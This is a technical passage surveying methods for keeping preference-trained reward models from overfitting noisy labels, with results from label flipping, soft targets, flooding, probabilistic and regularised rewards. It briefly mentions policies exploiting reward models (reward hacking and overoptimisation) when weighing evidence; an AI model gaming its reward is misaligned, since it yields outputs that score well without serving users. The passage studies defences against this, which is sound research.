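This loss does not prevent loss collapse, because it keeps pushing the margin up at every finite value. With μ = 3, a pair that already has a margin of 3 still receives an upward push of 0.5, compared with 0.047 under the ordinary loss. The adaptive margin does weaken the push on a suspicious label. With μ = −5.86, the push at a margin of zero is only 0.003. The push never reverses, so a wrong label keeps a little influence.

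The best method depended on the kind of pair:

| Pairs | Flipping | Soft labels | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest strength | Raised accuracy from below chance to about the level of ordinary pairs | Reduced overfitting about as well as flipping | Helped after flipping, most of all with soft labels |
| Strength near zero | – | Almost no effect | Slight improvement |
| Highest strength | – | Kept the training loss off zero and improved accuracy, which later declined | Slight improvement alone, best with soft labels |

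The success of flipping is good evidence that most of the lowest-strength labels were wrong. A model trained only on the flipped labels agreed with other human labels about as well as a model trained on ordinary pairs. Conventional noise-correction methods, which assume the same flip rate for every pair, had not worked well in the group's trials.

### One target that combines softening and flipping

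Wang and colleagues' final method sets the soft target to σ(μ), where μ is the average margin of the ten earlier reward models. The loss is then lowest when the new model's margin equals μ, so the new model learns to reproduce that average. For the question about studying, the target for the recorded label is 0.3%, which effectively flips the label. The target is 50% for the running routine and 99.99% for the singer's address.

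This method softens strong preferences very little. It protects against runaway margins because the ten models stopped training early, which limited their margins. If they had trained until every margin was enormous, σ(μ) would be a hard label again.

On the full HH-RLHF dataset, the ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps, near the end of the first epoch, and then fell. The adaptive margin alone reduced the fall but did not prevent it. Accuracy stayed stable with flipping and with the combined target. At its peak, the ordinary model scored higher than these methods on the original validation labels, but it lost that advantage on a validation set relabelled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the ordinary model fitting noise that the original validation labels share with the training labels. A developer who selects a reward model by its accuracy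 on noisy labels may therefore choose the wrong one.

But flipping does not prevent overconfidence. In the earlier paper, Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the probabilities the reward models assigned ended up close to 0 or 1 during training, with or without flipping the bottom 10%. This took about 5,000 steps with flipping and about 10,000 without. Wrong labels had limited the margins on similar pairs, and correcting them let those margins grow faster.

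### Policies trained on the adjusted reward models

Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on each reward model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their answers with those of a policy trained on the ordinary one. They used every reward model as it stood after one epoch, so the ordinary model had not yet suffered a second-epoch decline. The table gives wins, ties and losses over 100 prompts:

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
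|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22–72–6 | 21–58–21 | 65–10–25 | 49–15–36 |
| Flipping | 66–24–10 | 20–60–20 | 53–5–42 | 53–12–35 |
| Flipping and margin | 59–35–6 | 28–56–16 | 67–8–25 | 52–14–34 |
| Combined soft target | 69–24–7 | 24–60–16 | 64–8–28 | 61–5–34 |

Correcting labels made a large difference to harmlessness but little or none to helpfulness, where 24 wins to 16 losses could easily be due to chance. On Reddit summaries, the adaptive margin helped more than flipping labels. That dataset seems to have fewer wrong labels, since about 15% of its pairs had a negative strength, compared with 25% in HH-RLHF.

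The policies also did better on two general chatbot tests. The combined target raised the MT-Bench score from 5.82 to 6.32, and the combined-target policy won 55.3% of Arena-Hard comparisons with the ordinary policy. However, its Arena-Hard answers were 14% longer, and language-model judges tend to favour longer answers.

Training was also steadier with corrected labels. In a version of the experiment without a KL penalty, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew at a steady rate. With the ordinary and adaptive-margin reward models, it grew faster and faster in the later stages, with large fluctuations.

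The main drawback is that a developer must train ten reward models to produce the targets for an eleventh. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on models with 7 billion parameters.

### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues get soft targets from a single training run. Their method, iterative data smoothing, alternates between changing the model to fit the labels and changing the labels to fit the model:

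θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t), y(t))

yᵢ(t+1) = (1−γ) yᵢ(t) + γ σ(dᵢ(t+1))

Here θ stands for the model's weights, η for the learning rate, and L for the average loss. The target for the recorded label on comparison i, yᵢ, starts at 100% and at each update moves a fraction γ of the way towards the probability that the model gives that label.

When many comparisons support a margin, the model learns it before the labels have softened much, but if only one comparison supports it, the label softens first.

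The three-option example shows the difference. Option 1 has won 731 of 1,000 comparisons with option 2 and lost its only comparison with option 3. Suppose that each update changes the frequent pair's margin by the gap between its average target and the model's prediction, and the rare pair's by a thousandth of the gap. Let γ be 0.03. If the pairs do not affect each other, training goes as follows:

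| Updates | Target for the single label | Margin it produces | Average target for option 1 over option 2 | Margin it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 73.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 87% | 0.004 | 71.2% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.013 | 71.0% | 0.90 |
| 200 | 50.5% | 0.017 | 71.0% | 0.90 |

The isolated label drifts to about 0.5, leaving a margin of 0.017. Under the ordinary loss, the same label would produce a margin of 6.9 after a million updates, and the margin would still be growing. The frequent pair keeps most of its true margin of 1.0.

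In a real table of scores, the pairs affect each other, which helps here. The comparisons with option 2 raise option 1's score to about 0.45, while option 3's score stays near zero. The model therefore gives option 1 a 61% chance of beating option 3, and the target for the wrong label falls to 39%. A policy that maximises the score now picks option 1.

### How long the labels can keep moving

Zhu and colleagues prove that their idealised equations have only one resting point, at which the model is indifferent between any two options and every target is 50%. In this theory, the reward model is accurate on frequent pairs only for a limited time, so the method works only if training stops in time. The guarantee covers the period when the labels have barely moved. With the settings above, the prediction for option 1 over option 2 would rise towards 73% and then sink to about 51% after 200 updates.

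However, the problem comes from a simplification in the equations, which use one shared target for all comparisons of a pair, including those that option 1 lost, and pull it towards option 1's predicted chance of winning. The algorithm keeps a separate target for every comparison. Training can then settle at any set of scores once the targets match the model's predictions, which is why the frequent pair in the table settles at 0.90 instead of falling to zero. This prevents the slide into indifference, but it also means that the loss can no longer correct the model once every target matches its prediction.

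The experiments also used a much faster label update than the theory allows. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.7 and updated the labels once per epoch, so the original label keeps 30% of its weight after one epoch, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. In practice, the method is close to one epoch of ordinary training followed by training on the model's own predictions.

They also tried a version with better theoretical properties. It keeps the labels fixed but gives a pair less weight as the model's confidence in its label drops, and removes the pair once the running confidence falls to 50%. With unlimited data, the true rewards are a stationary point of this version, yet it performed worse and still overfitted. The guarantee was evidently a poor guide to how a network with more parameters than examples behaves.

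### Tests of iterative data smoothing

The smaller test used only 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, with the same kind of uneven coverage as the three-option example. As training continued, the expected loss on new comparisons rose under the ordinary loss, but fell and then levelled off with iterative data smoothing. When Zhu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy based on the smoothed rewards approached the best possible reward, while the policy based on the ordinary rewards got worse. A third method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely compared options, also failed, possibly because the rewards had no upper limit.

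Zhu and colleagues ran this test with a single random seed, and they acknowledge that the policy results depend heavily on which comparisons are in the sample. The test illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often the method succeeds.

The larger test, described earlier, used HH-RLHF prompts and responses and three reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. With the ordinary loss, all three models began to overfit after one or two epochs. With iterative data smoothing, the test loss kept falling until training converged. The larger models improved more after the first epoch, perhaps because they estimated the soft labels more accurately.

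Zhu and colleagues then trained a policy with 125 million parameters on each reward model, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The gold reward kept rising throughout the experiment with the smoothed reward models, whereas it fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary ones. This is a strong result because the ordinary reward models were also the checkpoints with the lowest evaluation loss, so they had not been trained to the point of collapse.

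The method needs monitoring during training because a bad set of labels in one epoch can damage the model in the next. At the end of every epoch, Zhu and colleagues therefore restored the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a large validation set. This step may explain some of the stability in the curves, but a developer without a large validation set could not rely on it.

### Setting the smoothing from the model's track record

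*Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) keeps the label-smoothing formula but varies ε with the model's confidence. Its method, confidence-aware label smoothing, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and records how often the response the model favours in each bin is the one labelled as worse. If the model has been wrong on 30% of the pairs where it was 80% to 85% confident, pairs in that bin get ε = 0.3. Ordinary training already produces these predictions, so the method adds almost no computation.

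Their argument for varying ε is that it reduces noise in the gradient. When people prefer a response 75% of the time, a single label of 0 or 1 has a mean squared error of 0.188 as an estimate of 0.75. Smoothing biases the target towards 50% but makes it vary less. The error is smallest, at 0.047, when ε is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.375. For a unanimous preference the best ε is 0, and for an even split it is 0.5. A developer who knew the 75% figure could use it directly as the target. The practical method is for cases where that figure is unknown, so it has to estimate reliability from groups of pairs.

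The algorithm uses the minority share as ε instead, which is 0.25 in this example. If the bins work perfectly and data are unlimited, a true preference of p above 50% becomes a prediction of p² + (1−p)². This is also the chance that two randomly chosen people agree. The table compares it with uniform smoothing:

| True preference | Uniform smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Confidence-aware smoothing |
|---|---|---|
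| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 75% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 98% |

The method preserves near-certain preferences, which uniform smoothing distorts most, at the price of flattening close ones.

The recorded error rate is a sound estimate of reliability in the first epoch, when the model predicts each pair before training on it. In later epochs, if the model has memorised the labels, it makes few mistakes on them and the error rate falls. This reduces the smoothing just as the model becomes overconfident.

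In Huang and colleagues' simulations with logistic regression, smoothing gave lower average test loss than training without it, but they set ε from the true probabilities. They then tested the practical method in DPO on language models with 7 billion and 15 billion parameters. GPT-4 and a separate reward model both preferred the resulting policies to those from the DPO baseline, and the advantage persisted when they changed the starting value of ε. They did not test a stand-alone reward model, and they warn that confidence is hard to estimate from sparse or poor data.

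### Labels that leave rare pairs where they started

A good response with few labels can also look poor by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study this in policies trained directly on preferences. If the starting policy favours an excellent response, one unlucky label can train it to avoid that response. They prove that, however large the dataset, DPO and several related methods can lose a fixed amount of true reward this way with probability at least 0.099.

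Their remedy, dynamic labels, moves each target towards the value at which the gradient is zero. Let w be the share of comparisons that one response has won, and l the current label. The gradient vanishes when

l = [σ(d) − (1−w)] / (2w − 1)

When a pair has been compared only once, w is 1 and this value is σ(d), so the update is the same as in iterative data smoothing. When people disagree about a pair, Zhu and colleagues' idealised equations eventually move the predicted preference to 50%, whereas dynamic labels let it settle at the observed split. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, with suitable step sizes, the margins of rarely compared pairs stay close to their initial values, while predictions for frequently compared pairs converge to the preferences in the data.

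They combined dynamic labels with POWER, their own alternative to DPO, which adjusts for response length and adds a term that keeps preferred responses likely. They tested it with Llama 3 8B on two datasets, Helpsteer2 and UltraFeedback, starting from either a lightly trained base version or Meta's finished Instruct version. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, with results for uniform smoothing in DPO from the same experiments:

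| Data and starting policy | DPO → with uniform smoothing | POWER → with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpsteer2, base | 18.5% → 19.1% | 29.6% → 31.5% |
| Helpsteer2, Instruct | 40.9% → 42.3% | 43.5% → 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5% → 21.1% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 44.2% → 45.0% | 46.9% → 49.0% |

Dynamic labels also raised the win rate on Arena-Hard in all four settings, by 1.3 to 3.5 points. Uniform smoothing lowered it in both base settings. The comparison is not exact, because the two kinds of smoothing were added to different objectives, but it suggests that softening labels selectively is more reliable than softening them all. In Helpsteer2's base setting, POWER already had most of its advantage over DPO without dynamic labels.

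### When a model's targets repeat its mistakes

Softening labels with a reward model's own predictions may remove evidence of the model's errors. Suppose the model has learned to prefer long answers and gives the longer of two responses an 80% chance of winning, but an annotator has rightly chosen the shorter one. Under iterative data smoothing with γ = 0.7, the target probability for the annotator's choice falls from 100% to 44% after one epoch, so the label now favours the longer answer. If the prediction stays the same, the target falls to 27% after two epochs.

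Averaging several models only partly solves this. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same base model on the same pairs, so averaging them cancels errors that depend on the order of the data but keeps any error that all ten learned.

Liu and colleagues partly defend taking soft targets from a trained model, treating the problem as a trade-off between bias and variance. Such targets vary less than individual labels, so a new model has less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove that this always reduces variance if the first model's errors cancel out over repeated training runs. But they concede that its predictions are usually biased towards the labels it was trained on, and that a model which has fitted every label only reproduces them. Soft targets therefore have to come from a model whose loss has not collapsed, or from one that was not trained on the pair in question.

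The published tests leave the objection largely unanswered. Zhu and colleagues' simulated annotators made only random errors, which similar pairs can correct. They acknowledge that bias in human preferences may also contribute to overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues' flipped labels agreed with other people's judgements, which rules out the worst case, that the models were overturning good labels at random. This agreement does not rule out a bias that most annotators share, because the validation labels would contain it too.

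## Randomised objectives and floors under the loss

Soft targets can repeat the mistakes of the model that supplied them. Randomness is another way to stop a reward model from fitting every label, and it requires no estimate of which labels are reliable. Developers can randomise the label, a threshold on the loss, the network or the reward itself. The random thresholds build on an older method that puts a fixed floor under the loss. Only some of these ideas have evidence from preference data:

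| Method | What happens during training | Evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Some labels change sides for a single step | Image classification |
| Fixed floor | The loss climbs back when it gets too low | Classification, regression and event prediction |
| Random floor | The floor moves from batch to batch | Image classification |
| Dropout | Random network units switch off for a step | Preference data, alongside other regularisers |
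| Random rewards | The model outputs a distribution, not a fixed score | Preference data |

### Flipping labels afresh at every step

Suppose that each time the model trains on a pair, the developer reverses its label with probability ε, for that step only. A reversal adds d to the loss, so the loss at any one step is

−log σ(d) + Zd

where Z is 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The average of Z is ε, so the average loss is −log σ(d) + εd, which is the label-smoothing loss. The best margin is also the same, at 2.20 when ε is 0.1.

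Random flips add noise to this average. The variance of the loss is ε(1−ε)d², which grows with the square of the margin d. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.66 at a margin of 2.20 and 3.0 at a margin of 10. The gradient with respect to the margin has a variance of ε(1−ε) at every margin. At a margin of 2.20, the gradient is zero under smoothing. Under random flips, it pushes the margin up with a magnitude of 0.1 in nine steps out of ten and down with a magnitude of 0.9 in the tenth.

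A developer could instead flip 10% of the labels once, before training, and keep them that way. In the first epoch, this has the same effect as drawing fresh flips, because the model sees each pair only once. From the second epoch on, fresh flips contradict some earlier labels, which keeps the best margin finite. Permanent flips never contradict earlier labels, so a large network can memorise them like any other label, and its loss can still collapse. *PaTaRM* used permanent flips, and its reward model fitted them and got worse.

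However, when flips are redrawn each epoch, it takes several epochs for many pairs to receive contradictory labels. At ε = 0.1, it takes seven epochs before more than half the pairs have been flipped even once. Label smoothing has the same average gradient without the noise, so it is the better choice for most developers, who train reward models for one or two epochs.

The idea comes from image classification. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *DisturbLabel*, replaced a random share of the labels with incorrect ones at every iteration and found that this prevented overfitting. They explain the effect as an implicit average over exponentially many networks, each trained on a different set of labels.

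A later variant, in *Disturbing Target Values for Neural Network Regularization* (2021), disturbs a label only if the network already predicts it fairly confidently, on the theory that these labels cause the overfitting. Applied to preference pairs, its threshold would exempt any label to which the model gives less than a 37% probability, so wrong labels below that threshold would keep their full effect on training.

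### A floor under the average loss

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, tackle the collapse of the loss directly. Their method, flooding, replaces the training loss L with

|L − b| + b

where b is a small positive number called the flood level. Above b, training proceeds as usual. Below b, the gradient changes direction, so training climbs until the loss is above b again. The change takes one line of code.

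Ishida and colleagues argue that other regularisers control the training loss only indirectly. Weak versions don't stop a large network from reaching near-zero loss, and it is hard to predict which setting will produce a given loss. Flooding lets the developer choose the training loss directly. The model then keeps moving among solutions with about the same training loss, and they expect it to move towards regions where small changes in the weights barely change the loss, which is often associated with better performance on new data. Their experiments are on classification.

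For a reward model, b could be set near the entropy of the labels, which is between 0.38 and 0.45 when labellers agree about 73% of the time. A floor at this level would rarely matter in the first epoch, because the loss on unseen pairs is usually higher, but it would stop the sharp drops in loss when the model sees the pairs again.

But L is the average loss over a batch, so the floor doesn't limit the margin of any single pair. Suppose b is 0.1 and a batch contains ten pairs. Nine could have margins of 20, with almost no loss, as long as the tenth has a loss of 1.0. The average would then be 0.1, so flooding wouldn't reduce the nine large margins.

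Flooding's gradient ascent also acts mainly on the wrong pairs. It pushes each margin d down with a force proportional to 1 − σ(d), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero but only 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Flooding therefore raises the average loss mainly by lowering margins that were already small. The most overconfident predictions barely change, except through features they share with other pairs.

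### A separate floor for each pair

*AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, iFlood, that applies the same loss floor to each training example separately. With a floor of 0.1 on preference pairs, the loss would be lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 90.5%, a reward margin of 2.25. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 has a similar optimum, but the two methods treat well-measured preferences differently.

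For the pair on which 75% of many labels favour response A, the loss on every label is above the floor at a margin of 1.10, so the floor has no effect and the model correctly predicts 75%. Label smoothing would lower the prediction to 70%. The floor distorts the prediction only when the preference is stronger than 90.5%, in which case the model predicts 90.5%.

The floor hardly corrects a margin that is already too large. If shared features have raised a pair's margin to 10, the gradient that reduces it is 0.00005 under the floor, compared with 0.1 under label smoothing.

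A constant floor also treats a wrong label like a right one. AdaFlood gives each example its own floor, based on how hard it is to predict. Bae and colleagues split the training data into parts and train auxiliary models, each with one part left out. Each model then predicts the labels in the part it has not seen. If it gives a recorded label the probability q, the floor for that example is

−log[(1−γ)q + γ]

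The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the recorded label gets. At γ = 0 the floor depends only on the auxiliary model, and at γ = 1 there is no floor.

AdaFlood acts as a soft target, because the loss on a pair is lowest when the model gives the label a probability of (1−γ)q + γ. With γ = 0.2, a label that the auxiliary model considers 95% likely gets a target of 96%. A label it considers 5% likely gets a target of 24%, so the main model learns to rank the responses in the opposite order to the label. If γ is 0.5 or more, AdaFlood can neutralise a label but never reverse it.

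The held-out predictions avoid one problem from the previous section, since an auxiliary model cannot have memorised a label it was not trained on. Biases that all the auxiliary models share remain.

Bae and colleagues prove that, if the floors are perfect, the best possible model minimises the AdaFlood loss, and a model that has memorised every label has exactly twice that loss. In practice, the floors are estimates. To save computation when estimating them for large networks, Bae's team trains one auxiliary model on all the data, then resets its last layers and retrains them with one part of the data left out. On an image dataset, the resulting floors had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those from 50 separately trained models.

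AdaFlood generally did better than the earlier flooding methods on images, text, tables and sequences of timed events. It was also more robust to noise and, on images, better calibrated. None of these tests used preference pairs.

### A floor that moves at random

Choosing a flood level takes many trial runs. *Jitter* (Cai, Peng and Du, 2021) avoids this search by drawing the level at random for every batch. The level still applies to the batch's average loss rather than to the loss on each pair, which is the main limitation of flooding.

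On average, a random floor works like a fixed floor at its median. When the loss is above the median, most draws fall below the loss, so training lowers the loss more often than it raises it. Floors drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 0.03 therefore behave much like a fixed floor of 0.02, with added noise.

Cai and colleagues also tried normal distributions with a median of zero. Since the loss is always positive, training descends more often than it climbs at every loss, so on average there is no floor. The climbing steps only slow the descent. With a standard deviation of 1 and a loss of 0.02, the average step is less than 2% of its usual size, which makes the method more like early stopping than flooding.

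They trained an image classifier five times with each method. The table gives its average test accuracy in per cent on three datasets:

| Floor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 65.8 | 92.1 |
| Fixed at 0.02 | 90.5 | 66.1 | 93.1 |
| Random, 0.01 to 0.03 | 90.6 | 66.4 | 93.2 |
| Random, normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 90.6 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Random, normal, standard deviation 1 | 89.7 | 65.5 | 91.9 |

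The random floors improved on the fixed one by half a point at most. The widest distribution is the most interesting case for reward modelling because, on CIFAR-10, it reduced overconfidence and produced the lowest test loss, but also the lowest accuracy.

### Dropout as noise in the margin

Dropout disables different units at each training step, so the score of a response and the margin between two responses vary from step to step. When this noise makes a positive margin negative, the loss on the pair is large.

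This noise can discourage large margins. If the network raises its margins by scaling up its final weights, the noise grows in proportion. If the noise is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of half the average margin, the margin is negative 2.3% of the time, and the average loss is lowest at an average margin of about 8. Beyond that, the occasional negative margins add more to the loss than the larger positive margins remove.

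But the network can avoid this limit by spreading its evidence over many units, so that losing a few hardly changes the score. If the noise is only a tenth of the margin, dropout almost never reverses the preference order, and the margin can keep growing. Dropout therefore discourages reliance on a few features but doesn't reliably limit confidence.

Christiano and colleagues used dropout in some of their preference-learning experiments. In image classification, Xie and colleagues found that dropout and random label replacement complemented each other.

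### Rewards with a mean and a spread

A developer can have the model predict how uncertain each reward is instead of adding noise to the network. This idea is older than the Bradley-Terry model. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Thurstone's 1927 model of comparisons treated each reward as a draw from a normal distribution.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines this with the logistic function. Its model, PURM, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. The predicted preference is the average of σ(z), where z is the difference between two rewards drawn from these distributions. If the means differ by 2, the prediction is 88% with no uncertainty, 82% when each reward has a standard deviation of 1, and 67% when each has a standard deviation of 3.

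Without the spread, the model can lower its loss on a wrong label only by moving the scores towards that label. The spread lets it raise the uncertainty instead, which moves the prediction towards 50% without changing which response has the higher mean.

However, the spread does not prevent loss collapse. On any training pair that the model ranks in the labelled order, the loss falls as the means move apart or the standard deviations shrink. If training continues until the model has memorised every label, it will assign each one a probability close to 1.

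Sun and colleagues trained PURM on four preference datasets for 2,000 steps, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives results on RewardBench, including its Chat Hard category, where the better response is difficult to identify:

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Overall loss | Chat Hard accuracy | Chat Hard loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 0.492 | 48.8% | 1.040 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 0.468 | 50.2% | 1.020 |
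| Average of five ordinary models | 84.8% | 0.466 | 50.2% | 1.027 |

PURM performed nearly as well as the five-model ensemble with about a fifth of the compute. But on Chat Hard, its loss was still well above 0.693, the loss from giving both responses equal scores, because its predictions were confident but about as accurate as guessing.

PURM did detect noisy labels. When Sun and colleagues reversed a share of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose as the share approached 50% and fell beyond that, as it should. The ensemble's uncertainty did not follow this pattern.

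Policy training with PURM subtracts λu from the mean reward, where λ is a positive constant and u is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of the policy's other recent responses. Overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distant ones. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model reached its best win rate around step 600 and then declined. With PURM and the penalty, the policy improved for longer and reached a higher peak. Because this comparison changes the reward model and also adds the penalty, it doesn't show how much the probabilistic loss contributed.

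Overlap is also an odd measure of uncertainty for this purpose. If every reward has a standard deviation of 1 and a strange response scores 20 above the rest, its reward distribution barely overlaps with theirs, so it receives almost no penalty. The penalty grows only once the policy produces many such responses, and it can never exceed λ.

### A loss with an optimum at finite confidence

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) prove in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* that their loss has a finite optimum. Their model, ICRM, reads several example comparisons before it scores a response, so a user can change how it scores responses by changing the examples. For each pair, it predicts a Beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1) over the probability that people prefer the first response. The distribution has mean μ = σ(d) and a concentration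 τ that measures confidence in that mean.

The loss has two parts. One rewards the model for giving the recorded label a high probability. The other is a KL divergence that penalises the model for moving away from a uniform distribution, in which every preference probability is equally likely. The weight of this penalty is λ/N, where N is the number of examples. The loss on a pair has a single minimum, at

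μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ) and τ = 2 + N/λ

The formula for μ matches the imaginary-vote rule for soft targets. It treats the label as N/λ unanimous votes and adds one vote to each side:

| λ | Examples | Best prediction | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 91.7% | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 98.8% | 4.39 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75.0% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 94.4% | 2.83 |

The theorem is much narrower than Hong and colleagues' claim that this is theoretically guaranteed to prevent reward model overoptimisation. For a fixed number of examples, the best prediction is exactly that of label smoothing with ε = 1/(2 + N/λ), even when people disagree about a pair. The guarantee therefore has the same gaps as label smoothing, both for wrong labels and for responses outside the training data.

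The penalty does matter in practice. Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction of the example comparisons and checked whether the model reversed its choice on the same fraction of new pairs. The table gives the average gap between the two fractions, so lower is better:

| Training loss | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
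| ICRM with a constant penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ICRM with the λ/N penalty | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Predicting a distribution did not consistently help without the penalty. However, the measure differs from ordinary calibration. A model that responded to 30% of examples being reversed by lowering its confidence to 70% on every pair would score badly, because it would not reverse any choices.

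Hong and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems without a KL penalty. They gave ICRM eight examples of correct and incorrect reasoning, and multiplied its score by its confidence to get the reward. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 37.2% to 53.8% with λ = 0.1, but only to 50.2% with stronger regularisation (λ = 0.5). Training with an ordinary reward model gave 51.4%, and training with a program that checked the final answers gave 50.4%. ICRM's lead over the ordinary model at λ = 0.1 was 12 of 500 problems, which could be chance.

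### Random rewards built from non-negative parts

Duan and colleagues randomise the reward in a different way. Their model, BNRM, computes the reward as a weighted sum of 1,024 non-negative factors that describe the response. The weights are also non-negative and are shared across all responses. During training, the model samples both the factors and the weights from learned distributions. KL penalties pull these distributions towards a prior that favours small values, so that only a few factors should matter for any response.

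The penalties have a coefficient of only 0.00001. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss stays above that until the margin reaches about 11.5, so the penalties probably do little to limit margins directly. Any benefit is more likely to come from their effect on the features the model learns.

BNRM performed well on noisy data. Duan and colleagues randomly flipped 25% of the labels in Unified-Feedback and trained reward models based on Gemma 2B. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

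| Pairs and method | Held-out pairs | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, ordinary | 66.0 | 61.5 | 65.8 | 61.1 |
| 40,000, label smoothing | 65.7 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 65.8 |
| 40,000, BNRM | 71.8 | 78.3 | 74.2 | 67.6 |
| 400,000, ordinary | 69.5 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| 400,000, label smoothing | 68.5 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| 400,000, BNRM | 74.4 | 84.7 | 75.0 | 70.5 |

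BNRM was the most accurate in every column. With 400,000 pairs, label smoothing made all four results worse. These comparisons don't separate the effect of BNRM's random draws from that of its non-negative factors. BNRM added only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

It reduced length bias but did not eliminate it. On pairs where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the model still usually chose the worse response.

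The policy results are weaker than reported. Duan and colleagues trained two policies with PPO and report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points across eight benchmarks, but the scores in the paper give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two benchmarks. One is TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, on which the score rose from 33% to 72%. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model so many facts, so it more likely changed how the model formats answers.

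On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 judged the BNRM policy better than its starting model in 50% of comparisons and worse in 22%. On a sample of 50 pairs, two human experts preferred the BNRM policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31%. Both comparisons are with the model before PPO, so they cannot show whether BNRM prevents more reward hacking than an ordinary reward model would. In a best-of-n test that did compare the two kinds of reward model, the ordinary model's choices got worse according to a gold reward model as selection pressure increased, while BNRM's choices remained consistent with the gold model's scores.

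## Limiting the size of rewards instead of softening labels

Label smoothing and soft targets change the prediction that training aims for. With ε = 0.1, the best prediction for a recorded label is 90%, however many labels support it. Developers can instead leave the target at 100% and penalise large scores, large weights or large changes to the network's features. If the penalty grows with the size of the margin, the best margin balances the penalty against fit to the labels, and it can be larger when more labels support it.

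### Penalising squared scores and weights

Suppose that the developer adds λ times the sum of the squared scores to the average loss. In the three-option example of Zhu and colleagues, the reward model is a table of scores, so the scores are its weights and this penalty is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Option 1 has won 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with option 2, and a single wrong label puts option 3 above option 1. Training to convergence gives these margins:

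| Method | Option 1 over option 2 | Option 3 over option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.00 | infinite |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 | 2.20 |
| Squared scores, λ = 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Squared scores, λ = 0.01 | 0.95 | −0.43 |
| Squared scores, λ = 0.1 | 0.68 | −0.33 |

With λ above about 0.00075, option 1 ranks first again, which label smoothing cannot achieve at any ε below 0.5. The thousand comparisons influence the scores far more than the single one does, so a penalty that hardly affects the margin set by the thousand can greatly shrink the margin set by the one. The penalty would limit the score of a good response with a single correct label just as much.

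In a neural network, weight decay acts on the scores only indirectly, and at common settings it has almost no effect. The usual implementation shrinks every weight at each step by the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.000005 and a decay of 0.01, 400 steps shrink the weights by 0.002%. A much stronger setting would pull the weights towards zero rather than towards the values that the language model learned in pretraining. Christiano and colleagues tuned the strength using the gap between training and validation loss.

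### Centring the two scores in a pair

A different penalty, now an option in training libraries, looks similar but has another purpose. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine the scores of several reward models by taking their median or minimum. The Bradley-Terry loss lets each model add any constant to all its scores for a prompt, so one model's scores might run from 10 to 12 and another's from −1 to 1. The minimum would then always come from the second model. To remove this freedom, they added a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

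η · (r_w + r_l)²

Here r_w is the score of the response labelled better, r_l is the score of the other, and η is a small positive number. The paper adds the penalty to an objective that training maximises, which would reward large sums. The penalty has to be subtracted from that objective or added to a loss.

The penalty doesn't limit the margin of an isolated pair. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the penalty depends only on their sum, so training can keep reducing the loss without changing the penalty by raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount indefinitely.

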